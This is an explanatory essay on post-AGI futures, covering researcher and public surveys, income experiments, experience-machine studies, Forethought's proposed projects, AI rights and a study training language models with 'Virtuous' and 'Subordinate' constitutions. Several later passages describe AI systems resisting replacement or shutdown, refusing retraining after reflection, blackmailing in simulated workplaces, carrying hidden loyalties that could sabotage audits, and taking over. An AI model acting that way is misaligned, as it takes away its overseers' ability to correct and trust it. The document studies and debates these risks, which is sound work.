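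Some talks covered more specific ways forward. Richard Ngo suggested that very unequal beings might live together well if their relations resembled those between parents and children. Beatrice Erkers described two near-term scenarios. In one, countries coordinate to limit AI agents and rely on AI tools instead. In the other, decentralised development spreads technology widely. Both scenarios start closer to the present than most visions in the EA Forum survey.

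Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which society respects human interests after AGI. The best plan still seemed to him to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Kulveit and colleagues cite a reason to doubt that relying on property rights would work. Beren Millidge, who writes about AI, argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology advances quickly. His example is England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

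Duvenaud also wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025, and *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a third in Berkeley for May 2026. Its programme ranged from Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" to David Krueger on how to pause AGI development. The organisers were still asking whether any stable political system could preserve human values that give no competitive advantage.

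## Surveys and experiments on what people want and how they fare

Most visions of life after AGI come from a small circle of philosophers and AI researchers. Surveys can show what other people expect and hope for, and experiments can test some of the visions' assumptions about money, work and pleasure. For example, the leisure culture in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* depends on people being able to live well without jobs, and economists have tested parts of that assumption by giving money to randomly chosen people.

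### What AI researchers expect in the long run

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Each time, it has asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assume that such machines will eventually exist and assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, including an extremely bad one such as human extinction.

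*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part. The online summary *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives these results for the 2,704 who answered the question about long-run impact:

| Long-run impact on humanity | Mean answer | Median answer |
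|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

On average, respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 52% and the two bad ones 27%. The mean for "extremely good" was more than twice the median because some respondents were very optimistic. Few were confident either way. About 64% gave some probability to both extremes, and nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance.

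Researchers were more hopeful in 2016 than in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one. By 2023, the chance given to an extremely good outcome had halved to 10%, while the chance given to an extremely bad one was still 5%. Opinion may have shifted less than this suggests, because AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six venues in 2023, compared with two conferences in 2016.

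AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When AI Impacts asked directly about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

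The same survey asked how much concern various developments deserve over the next thirty years. Between 69% and 72% of respondents thought authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a similar share said so about growing inequality. Only 46% said so about powerful AI with badly set goals. So the dangers that MacAskill counts mainly under Flourishing worried more of these researchers than misaligned AI did. But the question doesn't separate how likely a danger is from how bad it would be, and thirty years is a short time by longtermist standards.

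### How much the wording matters

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and their mean answer was 16.2%. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, and their mean answer was 19.4%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one way for the first to happen. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

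Both figures are also well above the 9% that respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes when they had to divide their probability among five outcomes. Some may have considered disempowerment bad but not extremely bad. The gap may also mean that many respondents had no settled estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked.

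Critics have also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that a worried minority didn't produce the median, but not that the median is accurate, since AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting.

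A much smaller survey found a similar mix of hope and worry. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a very good or fairly good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative effect, and 9.7% an extremely negative one.

### From the answers to an estimate of Flourishing

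The AI Impacts table does not estimate Flourishing, because the survey's example of an extremely good impact, "rapid growth in human flourishing", uses the word in its everyday sense. Common-sense utopia would surely count as extremely good, even though Moorhouse and MacAskill think it might fall far short of a best feasible future.

Suppose two readers accept the mean answers from 2023 and count an extremely bad outcome as a failure to Survive, which makes S 91%. One has an easygoing moral view and the other a fussy one, so they give the outcomes different values on a scale where a best feasible future is worth 1.

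| | Easygoing view | Fussy view |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| On balance good | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| More or less neutral | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| On balance bad | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Extremely bad | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting F | 51% | 1.7% |
| Gain from solving flourishing, divided by gain from solving survival | about 10 | about 580 |

Both readers accept the same forecast, but one thinks flourishing is a nearly sixty times larger problem, relative to survival, than the other does. Surveying more AI researchers wouldn't bring their estimates closer, because they disagree about what is valuable.

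The survey also has no category for futures worse than extinction, so respondents who feared astronomical suffering would have had to put it in the same category as an empty universe. If the easygoing reader valued an "on balance bad" future at −0.3 instead of 0.1, F would fall from 51% to 43%.

### A vote on which problem to work on

Voters in the EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week, held from 17 to 23 March 2025, voted on the choice between the two agendas. *Announcing*, the post that introduced the event, gives the statement under debate: on the margin, reducing the chance of "our" extinction is better than making the futures in which we survive more valuable. "On the margin" means voters had to consider where some additional effort would do the most good, not how a whole movement should divide its resources.

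Forum users placed their avatars on a scale from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and could attach an explanation. The *Discussion Thread* showed each commenter's first vote and, if it had changed, the latest one. This is more informative than a simple tally because readers can see which arguments people gave when they changed their minds.

The organisers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including digital minds. This makes the result hard to interpret. If misaligned AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that would not count as extinction. Someone who thought preventing such a takeover was the most important task in the world should therefore have disagreed with the statement.

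One commenter in the *Discussion Thread* reasoned this way. They thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, but that reducing it almost entirely meant improving the futures in which humanity survives. Literal extinction seemed to them mostly a risk from future wars. In the SF model, by contrast, an AI takeover that leaves a nearly worthless future counts as a failure to Survive. Someone could therefore vote "disagree" because they want to prevent AI takeover or because they think too many people already work on that.

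The voters were also self-selected. They read a forum devoted to effective altruism, visited it that week and cared enough about the question to answer. Many had presumably read the same essays on longtermism, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation of those essays. Avatars on the front page let people see where others stood before voting. More votes collected this way would give a more precise estimate of opinion on the forum, but no more information about opinion elsewhere.

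### What the public hopes for

In two surveys, specialists were a little over three times as likely as the public to be hopeful about AI's impact. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The two surveys questioned different people in different ways, so the lower figures in the 2026 paper don't show that opinion fell.

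The surveys also differ on particular benefits. Most of Pew's experts expected AI to help medical care and the economy. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* found no area in which most practitioners or most of the public expected an overall benefit. Inaccurate information was among the main worries in both surveys.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about AI's scientific advances but concerned that it may take jobs. It also reports that they want to slow AI's development without stopping it. These hopes and fears are reasonable, and they concern things that respondents might live to see. A medical breakthrough in 2035 could matter enormously to them but have almost no effect on which values shape civilisation in a million years.

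Pew's question covers only the next twenty years. The other question's "long-term" has no fixed limit, but most respondents probably take it to mean their own lifetimes or their children's. Neither question is about the distant future in the sense longtermists mean.

Some newer questions address the parts of a good life more directly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel of experts and skilled forecasters how AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships, think creatively, solve problems and make difficult decisions. People could lose all four abilities even as their society grew steadily richer, so the answers might reveal a worry that a question about AI's overall impact would miss. The panel's other question about AI's impact covered only the United States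 and, like Pew's, only the next twenty years.

Even a survey about the next million years couldn't question many of those affected, such as future people and farmed animals. People today can say what they want for these groups, and those answers would help politicians who need support for a policy. But majorities have been badly wrong about what they owed to others, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples of slavery and the subjugation of women.

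### Paid work compared with the same money

If AI does all the work, a generous society could replace everyone's wages. Whether that would be enough depends on what people get from work besides money.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh to paid work, weekly cash payments of equal value, or a control group. The first two groups received the same income, so any difference between them had to come from the work. Employment improved psychosocial well-being, including mood, stress and self-worth, substantially more than cash did. At the end, 66% of the workers were willing to keep working without pay for a while.

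Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the work itself helped these people. It is less clear which part of the work helped. A job can fill empty days, bring people into contact with others and make them feel needed. Clubs, sport and study could provide the first two without any economic need for labour. Being needed is harder to replace once machines do everything better, and Bostrom tries to solve this problem with his schemes for artificial purpose.

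The setting also limits what the experiment can show about a rich society. Refugees in the camps were poor, faced tight restrictions on employment and had few other ways to spend their time. A person with money, freedom to travel and a choice of hobbies might miss a job much less. But the experiment lasted only about two months, and decades without a role could do more harm than such a short study could detect.

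### Regular payments and lottery prizes

OpenResearch, an American nonprofit, tested the effects of giving people in a rich country money with no conditions. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. One thousand low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payments led recipients to work a little over an hour less each week and to spend much of that time on leisure.

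A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* by Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), found that giving people $36,000 over three years reduced stress and improved food security considerably at first, but the improvements were short-lived.

Participants knew the payments would end after three years. Anyone who gave up a career would then have had to find another job, so the small change in working hours is weak evidence of what people would do with a permanent income. Nearly everyone around them also still had a job, and social life, status and daily routine were still organised around work, which may not be true after AGI.

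An experiment in rural Kenya deals with part of this problem. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages a basic income for twelve years, so people's neighbours received it too. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports that after about two years people were not working less overall, though many had moved from wage work to running their own businesses. But the payments were small, and in a poor village extra money can make work more rewarding by paying for stock or equipment. That reason to keep working would disappear if machines could do the same work for almost nothing.

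Lotteries produce much larger and more lasting changes in wealth. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. Because chance decided who won, the comparison avoids the problem that rich people differ from poor people in many other ways.

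Winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. A prize of $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, $1 million would move someone from the middle of the population to roughly the 64th or 65th percentile of life satisfaction, which is a worthwhile gain but far from utopia.

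Earlier work by the same team also found that winners reduced their earnings only modestly, so many people evidently keep working when they need the money less. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that people would become idle after AGI, but the winners who kept working still had jobs that somebody wanted done, and people after AGI may not.

The lottery studies also can't show what happens when everyone becomes rich together, because a winner gains wealth relative to friends and neighbours. If part of a winner's satisfaction comes from being better off than others, general abundance would bring less satisfaction than a lottery win. It might also bring less strain, if some of the strain of sudden wealth comes from envy or requests for money.

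In all these experiments, researchers measured effects on existing people over a couple of decades at most. The results can inform the choice between an income policy and a jobs policy after AGI. But estimating F also requires knowing how many minds the future will contain and what kinds of lives they will have, and studies of payments to Swedish lottery players and Kenyan villagers provide no evidence about either.

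### Income and meaning across countries

The Global Flourishing Study uses "flourishing" in the sense of individual well-being. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues published the first main results in *The Global Flourishing Study* (2025), based on more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. The researchers plan to question the same people every year for several years. Respondents rate themselves from 0 to 10 on twelve questions, two for each of six areas:

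- happiness and life satisfaction
- mental and physical health
- meaning and purpose
- character and virtue
- close social relationships
- financial and material stability

People in richer countries tended to report greater financial security and rate their lives more highly overall, but they also tended to report less meaning in their lives. Indonesia had one of the highest average scores across the areas measured and Japan had one of the lowest, although Japan is far richer.

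This pattern suggests that abundance alone may not make life feel worthwhile. It would fit the worry in *Deep Utopia* that people lose their sense of purpose as their effort becomes less necessary. But the countries differ in many ways besides income. Poorer countries are often more religious, for instance, and a shared faith can give people purpose and community. If that is the main reason for the pattern, a society could grow rich without losing meaning as long as it kept its religion or found another source of purpose and community.

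Cultures may also differ in how people use a scale from 0 to 10. If modesty leads people in one country to avoid the top scores, its average will look low even if their lives go well. Following the same people over time will help, because researchers can compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones. They could then check whether people report less meaning after they lose or leave their jobs, though those people would still live in a world that depends on human labour.

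The study measures several things that a survey of happiness alone would leave out, and researchers could use a similar study to monitor human lives during the transition to AGI. It would not measure how other minds fare, such as digital minds that suffer while they keep humans comfortable.

### Whether people want more than pleasant experience

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A person inside might believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and took this as a sign that people care about more than how their lives feel.

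The example matters for post-AGI futures because the value of a cosmos full of blissful machines depends on whether experience is all that counts.

In Dan Weijers's 2014 study, *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, 84% of participants declined to connect to the machine. But they might have had reasons that Nozick wanted to set aside, such as a fear that the machine would break or a dislike of change.

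Felipe De Brigard tested the second reason in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the story. He told students to imagine that their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine and that they could now leave. If people simply preferred reality, nearly all should have left. The share who chose to stay was 46% when he told them nothing about their real life and 87% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison.

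Much of the resistance to Nozick's machine therefore seems to come from attachment to the life people already have. The prison version is weaker evidence for this, because someone can value reality highly and still refuse a real life in prison. In the version that gave no information about the real life, slightly more than half chose to give up everything they knew for a life that might have been worse. That is hard to explain if they cared only about pleasant experience.

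In *Nozick's Experience Machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) changed the technology instead. Fewer than a third of their participants would plug into the machine, but about half would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and a large majority would take a pill that improved how well they functioned. People were much more willing to accept an improvement that let them stay in the real world. Designers of a post-AGI society might therefore meet less resistance by offering better health, memory or mood than by offering a virtual paradise.

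The participants answered questions about an imaginary offer, and many were students. People who had grown up with convincing virtual worlds, or who had no job or unfinished project to leave behind, might answer differently. Their answers would still describe a preference, which philosophers who think only experience matters can call a mistake. Each participant also chose for one life, usually their own. Someone could refuse the machine for themselves and still think it good to create blissful minds that had never known anything else.

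## Projects, AI experiments and the overlap with risk reduction

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then face a series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could leave some of these decisions, but not all, to later, more capable AI systems. A coup, for example, might succeed before such systems existed to help prevent it.

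MacAskill listed possible responses in *How to Make the Future Better*, and warned that some of them might turn out to do harm. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* later proposed eight projects that people could start now, roughly in order of promise:

1. an independent organisation that tests the character of AI systems
2. AI that can do big-picture research on strategy and philosophy
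3. checks on AI models for sabotage and hidden loyalties
4. an organisation that makes deals with misaligned AI systems
5. tools that help the public reason well
6. tools that help people negotiate and keep agreements
7. an institute for space governance
8. a coalition of machine-learning scientists who would act together if AI companies crossed certain red lines

### What the projects would do

A would-be dictator could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person, or a few company insiders could train models that appear to serve the public but secretly serve the insiders. Forethought also worries that a small group might keep the best AI for strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons design to itself. To prevent such takeovers, companies could train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers. Outside auditors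 could look for hidden loyalties, though they would first have to check whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage the audit. The same audits might expose misaligned goals that nobody intended, so this work also helps with survival.

Whoever builds superintelligence will have to decide whom it obeys, and might end up governing the world in practice. MacAskill's model for sharing that control among countries is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade other countries to join. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects research on how countries might develop AGI together, but Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue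 most of it.

Other groups have some influence over these projects now. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host essential parts of the chip industry, so they could bargain with the United States. AI companies can't easily replace their researchers until AI can do the research, so Forethought wants the scientists' coalition to form soon.

MacAskill gives an argument for concentrating decisions. If the future's value is a product of several factors, getting all of them right matters a great deal. Suppose society faces five challenges and failing any one makes the future worthless. If five independent decision-makers each handle one challenge with a 60% chance of success, they will all succeed only about 8% of the time. A single decision-maker who is equally likely to be right or wrong about everything will succeed half the time. MacAskill still prefers to spread power, partly because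 people who seek power for good ends may misjudge themselves. The example also assumes that the person in charge has an even chance of being wise, which is optimistic if ruthless people are more likely to win absolute power.

The first country or company to reach resources in space may simply keep them. Forethought suggests that new space laws and treaties include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. Hardly anyone expects such travel soon, so the clause might meet little resistance. Other ideas include inspecting every payload launched beyond orbit, dividing the solar system's resources evenly among everyone alive while reserving some for future generations, and banning interstellar travel until a date such as 2100. The space industry apparently spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so even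 a small institute might have some influence.

Forethought is much less confident about its work on space than about its other projects, because space may become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion. Enforcement is also difficult. In September 2026 Forethought published an article on using superintelligent surveillance of space probes to prevent "galactic anarchy". Whoever controlled a system that could watch every probe would have enormous power.

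AI tools for reasoning and coordination could, for example, score public figures on how accurate their past claims were, or inspect two rivals' secret data and reveal to each only whether the other was keeping a treaty. Forethought also hopes to make AI good at strategy and philosophy three to six months earlier than it would otherwise be, by collecting training examples and preparing to spend well over $100 million on running the systems.

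Wei Dai questioned this last idea in a comment on MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). Dai argued that people have only their own judgement to assess philosophical progress, and that AI systems may find it easier to exploit that judgement than to make real progress. The objection has less force against tools whose results people can check, such as short-term forecasts.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each project would affect the two aims, based mostly on Forethought's reasoning. Nobody has measured these effects.

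| Project | Effect on Surviving | Effect on Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI-enabled autocracy | Mixed: audits can reveal misaligned AI, but spreading power leaves more actors able to cause a catastrophe | Large gain: a dictator is unlikely to reflect well or let others try better ideas |
| Shared control of superintelligence projects | Mixed: cooperation can reduce racing, but joint decisions may be slow in an emergency | Likely gain: no single ruler or country chooses the future alone |
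| Space governance | Probably small: limits on resource grabs could ease competition | Possibly very large, because nearly all resources are in space, but very uncertain |
| AI rights | Mixed: fair treatment gives AI systems less reason to rebel, but early rights could weaken human control | Very large in either direction, if most future minds are digital |
| AI character | Mixed: good values make takeover less harmful, but an AI that trusts its own values may resist correction | Large gain if the values are good |
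| Reasoning and coordination tools | Likely gain: people notice dangers sooner and can verify agreements | Likely gain: people make better decisions and more trades |
| Deals with misaligned AI systems | Likely gain: the systems have a reason to reveal themselves | Small gain: people gain experience of dealing fairly with AI |
| Slowing the intelligence explosion | Likely gain: researchers have longer to make AI safe | Likely gain, unless a single group enforces the slowdown and keeps power |
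| Preventing catastrophes short of extinction | Small gain: damaged societies are more vulnerable | Likely gain: survivors of a disaster may be less democratic and less trusting |

Many of these projects would appeal to people who have never heard of longtermism. A reader of *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* noticed that promoting peace, democracy and good government is close to what people ordinarily think is good. The reader found this reassuring, because it gives the agenda common ground with other people, but also a little suspicious.

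### Slowing the intelligence explosion

The two agendas overlap most clearly on the value of more time. Safety researchers could use it to make AI systems more reliable, and governments could use it to decide who controls those systems and what rights the systems have. If an economy doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Forethought expects that even most political leaders would find this too fast, since people who already hold power have little reason to risk a new world order.

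Competition is the main obstacle. If either the United States or China slowed down, the other could speed up and take the lead. If they faced this choice only once, each side may do better by racing, whatever the other does. MacAskill thinks the countries are in a repeated game, because each would soon discover that the other had broken an agreement and could respond. That is plausible only if they discover it in time. If a few months of secret progress could give one side a permanent advantage, the other would never get a chance to respond.

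The United States might gain time by building a large lead and then slowing down when AI became dangerous. It could avoid merging different companies' computers, since merging them would give the largest training runs roughly three times as much computing power. It could also keep humans involved in research decisions. China might even accept an American lead in return for a credible promise to share power and benefits.

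Sharing could also serve American interests. Suppose the whole prize is 1,000 units and a country values *x* units at *x* / (1 + *x*), the formula used earlier. The country would value a guaranteed 80% of the prize at about 0.999, and an 80% chance of the whole prize, with nothing otherwise, at about 0.80. If it valued every unit equally, it would be indifferent between the two.

Physical growth would be easier to limit than software progress, because inspectors can count power stations and chip factories, but a company could improve its algorithms without building anything visible. Rules against seizing resources in space would also limit industrial growth to a much lower level.

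Dai doubts that people can solve problems such as AI consciousness without a pause in AI development lasting several decades. MacAskill replies that short delays may be the most valuable. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of the available time, stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year does as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier. He thinks the advantage of short delays is even larger than this.

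Dai responds with a model in which several problems all have to be solved. Suppose the chance of solving one problem is 50% without a pause, and each decade of pause halves the chance of failure. The table compares a world with one such problem to a world with four independent ones.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
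| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade adds half as much to the chance of solving it as the first, but with four, the second decade adds slightly more than the first to the chance of solving them all. A six-month pause would raise the chance of solving all four by only about one percentage point. But the problems may not be independent, since better institutions or a better understanding of minds could help with several at once. The exchange includes reasons to want both short and long slowdowns, and the disagreement is mainly about whether a short one would be enough.

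AI companies have also begun to ask for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has proposed verified disclosure of how companies allocate computing power as a first step.

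The two agendas can still lead to different views on how to slow AI development. Putting all advanced AI work in one project could end a dangerous race, but MacAskill thinks concern for Flourishing makes such plans less attractive unless they divide power among several companies or democracies.

### AI rights

The agendas could conflict more sharply over rights for AI systems, such as protection from suffering, ownership of property and earnings, and a vote. If most future minds are digital and some are conscious, treating them purely as property could do enormous harm.

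Granting AI systems every right at once could also be a serious mistake. If a million of them could vote and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 months. An AI that owned property could buy computing power or hire other systems. If it also had a right to refuse retraining or shutdown, humans would lose some of their main protections against a misaligned system.

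But refusing all rights also has dangers. An AI that people can delete at any time has little to lose by rebelling, whereas one with an income and decent treatment may prefer to keep what it has. Companies that had to pay AI systems for their work might also automate research more slowly. So economic and welfare rights could reduce or increase the risk of takeover, depending on how capable the systems are and what they want.

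Asking the systems what they want may not settle the question. Forethought expects companies to train AI not to demand rights, so that they can keep owning it and profiting from its labour. Most discussion so far has been about consciousness and welfare, and MacAskill wants people to consider economic and political rights before companies and customers get used to complete ownership of AI.

Deals with AI systems are a more limited approach that could serve both aims. A company might offer an AI money for proving that it is misaligned, or for evidence that another system is. Forethought suggests that an independent organisation could hold the money, build a record of never lying to AI systems, and find ways to make the deals legally binding. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill discussed "honesty strings", phrases that companies would promise never to use deceptively, so that an AI could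 tell a real offer from a test.

The deals work best with AI systems that dislike risk. MacAskill thinks current models may have picked up some caution from human writing, and he cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a person always maximises expected utility and would, at any level of wealth, reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. That person must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. If an AI fit this description, its slight caution about small bets would make it extremely reluctant to gamble on taking over the world. But people who turn down small bets do accept some large ones, so their caution doesn't follow this pattern, and the caution of an AI trained on human behaviour might not either.

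MacAskill also suggests making early decisions about AI rights explicitly temporary, because nobody yet knows which rights are appropriate. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after 19 years so that one generation couldn't bind the next. Expiry dates would reduce the danger of locking in a mistake, but AI systems that expected to lose their property or protections might act before the deadline.

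### Correction or good values

Forethought ranks work on AI character first partly because AI systems may eventually do most of the world's work, including advising leaders and running armies. MacAskill describes a range of possible characters, from a pure tool that helps its user do anything to an AI with goals entirely its own, which helps people only when that serves those goals or when they pay it.

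AI safety researchers have several approaches to making AI systems safe. *Control* means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries, for example by having other systems monitor it. A *corrigible* AI accepts correction, so people can retrain it or shut it down. A *value-aligned* AI wants to do good. Researchers can pursue all three, but Forethought argues that anyone concerned with Flourishing should give more weight to good values than someone who cares only about preventing takeover.

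An AI's character matters even if people remain in control, because they will probably rely on AI advice. A president whose advisers have good character is likely to do better than one surrounded by flatterers. Character also matters because attempts to keep control might fail, and control and corrigibility do nothing for the quality of the future once an AI has escaped them. An AI that cared somewhat about humans could leave them a flourishing society on Earth while it took resources elsewhere, and it might use those resources for something valuable.

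MacAskill hopes for AI that is uncertain about ethics and motivated to do whatever is actually good, so that it can revise its views. An AI with slightly wrong values may try to preserve them, while one with slightly flawed methods of reflection might still correct itself. But the designers of such an AI can't easily predict what it will conclude. After long reflection, it might decide that letting humans retrain it would be wrong. Companies also want predictable products and have little commercial reason to build systems that reach controversial moral conclusions. MacAskill accepts that the conflict between good values and corrigibility may be real and serious.

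He favours more modest "prosocial drives" for AI that advises ordinary users, which stop short of promoting a particular moral view. If a user asked for help with a selfish plan, the AI might remind them how it would affect other people. Wiblin pointed out that many people would find this creepy, especially if they disagreed with the company that chose the values. An organisation that tested models against their published rules could at least show users what kind of influence they were accepting. Few people do such work now, and the interview summary mentions a report that Google DeepMind has no team dedicated to AI character.

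### Training models to be virtuous or subordinate

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested a version of this choice on language models. They wrote three "constitutions", or sets of principles for a model to follow. The Virtuous constitution drew on Aristotle's ethics and encouraged excellence, honesty and justice, but also autonomy and a sense of self-worth. The Subordinate constitution drew on Aristotle's account of a "natural slave" and encouraged obedience and acceptance of goals set by humans. The Generic constitution contained ordinary principles for a helpful and harmless assistant.

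To apply a constitution, the researchers first had a model with no safety training answer a request. They then used the constitution to criticise and rewrite the answer, and trained the model on the improved version. They did this with Mistral-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large.

They tested the models for two kinds of danger:

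- For existential risk, they asked whether models would endorse 779 statements in 13 categories, such as wanting power or resisting oversight. They also put models through 50 conversations in which a user pressed them to give up something like decision-making authority, and 240 scenarios in which the model learned that its organisation planned to replace or restrict it.
- For misuse, they used HarmBench, a standard test of whether models help with harmful requests such as making weapons or harassing people, along with simulated tasks at work.

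Before safety training, Mistral-7B gave unsafe responses to 96% of the HarmBench requests and risky answers to 64.7% of the statements. After training, the Virtuous models endorsed significantly more risky statements than the others at every level of training, and the Subordinate models endorsed the fewest. On misuse, however, the Virtuous models were about as safe as the Generic ones, and the Subordinate models were less safe than both. The larger models showed the same contrast between Virtuous and Subordinate training, including in how they acted in simulated workplaces.

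The researchers also gave models with Generic training additional training of one other kind. Virtuous training made them endorse risky statements more often without making them easier to misuse. Subordinate training made them endorse such statements less often but made them easier to misuse. This strengthens the evidence that the constitutions caused the differences, because the models started from the same point.

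The title overstates what the experiment found. The Virtuous constitution explicitly promoted autonomy and self-worth, and the tests counted willingness to stand one's ground as risky. In the workplace scenarios, a model could score badly by asking managers to reconsider a decision, although the same measure included blackmail. To a considerable extent, then, the tests detected a disposition that the researchers had taught the model. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers traits that would make a very capable AI harder to control, not whether it would want to harm people.

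The trade-off with the AI's own well-being depends more on philosophical assumptions than on the experiment. Nobody has shown that these models have any well-being. The claim that subordination would harm them assumes that rational beings need autonomy to flourish. If well-being means getting what one wants, an AI that wanted only to serve might do very well. A different account of virtue could also give more weight to humility, and count accepting correction as virtuous for as long as humans have no good way to check an AI's judgement.

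The result about misuse is more useful for people trying to prevent coups. An AI that obeys whoever has authority will probably obey a dictator who acquires it, so a strongly subordinate system could reduce one danger while increasing another. The experiment doesn't show whether a constitution could make a model accept shutdown and also firmly refuse to help anyone seize power. The two are compatible in principle, because a model can refuse a request without resisting its own correction.

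### Measuring whether AI helps people live well

Other researchers start from the user's well-being. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) compare AI safety to the psychology of mental illness, from which researchers learned a great deal about suffering but much less about living well. They report that current models reject more than 97% of harmful requests, but a model that never gives a prohibited answer can still flatter its users or encourage them to chat when they would rather learn something.

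Laukkonen and colleagues define positive alignment as developing AI that remains safe while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users help to choose and that allow for different values. Developers would first decide what good outcomes look like and build tests for them. They would then add more examples of wise and helpful behaviour to the training data, draw on many cultures, and keep adjusting the system as people used it. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that a model with good aims would avoid harms such as flattery without needing a separate rule for each one.

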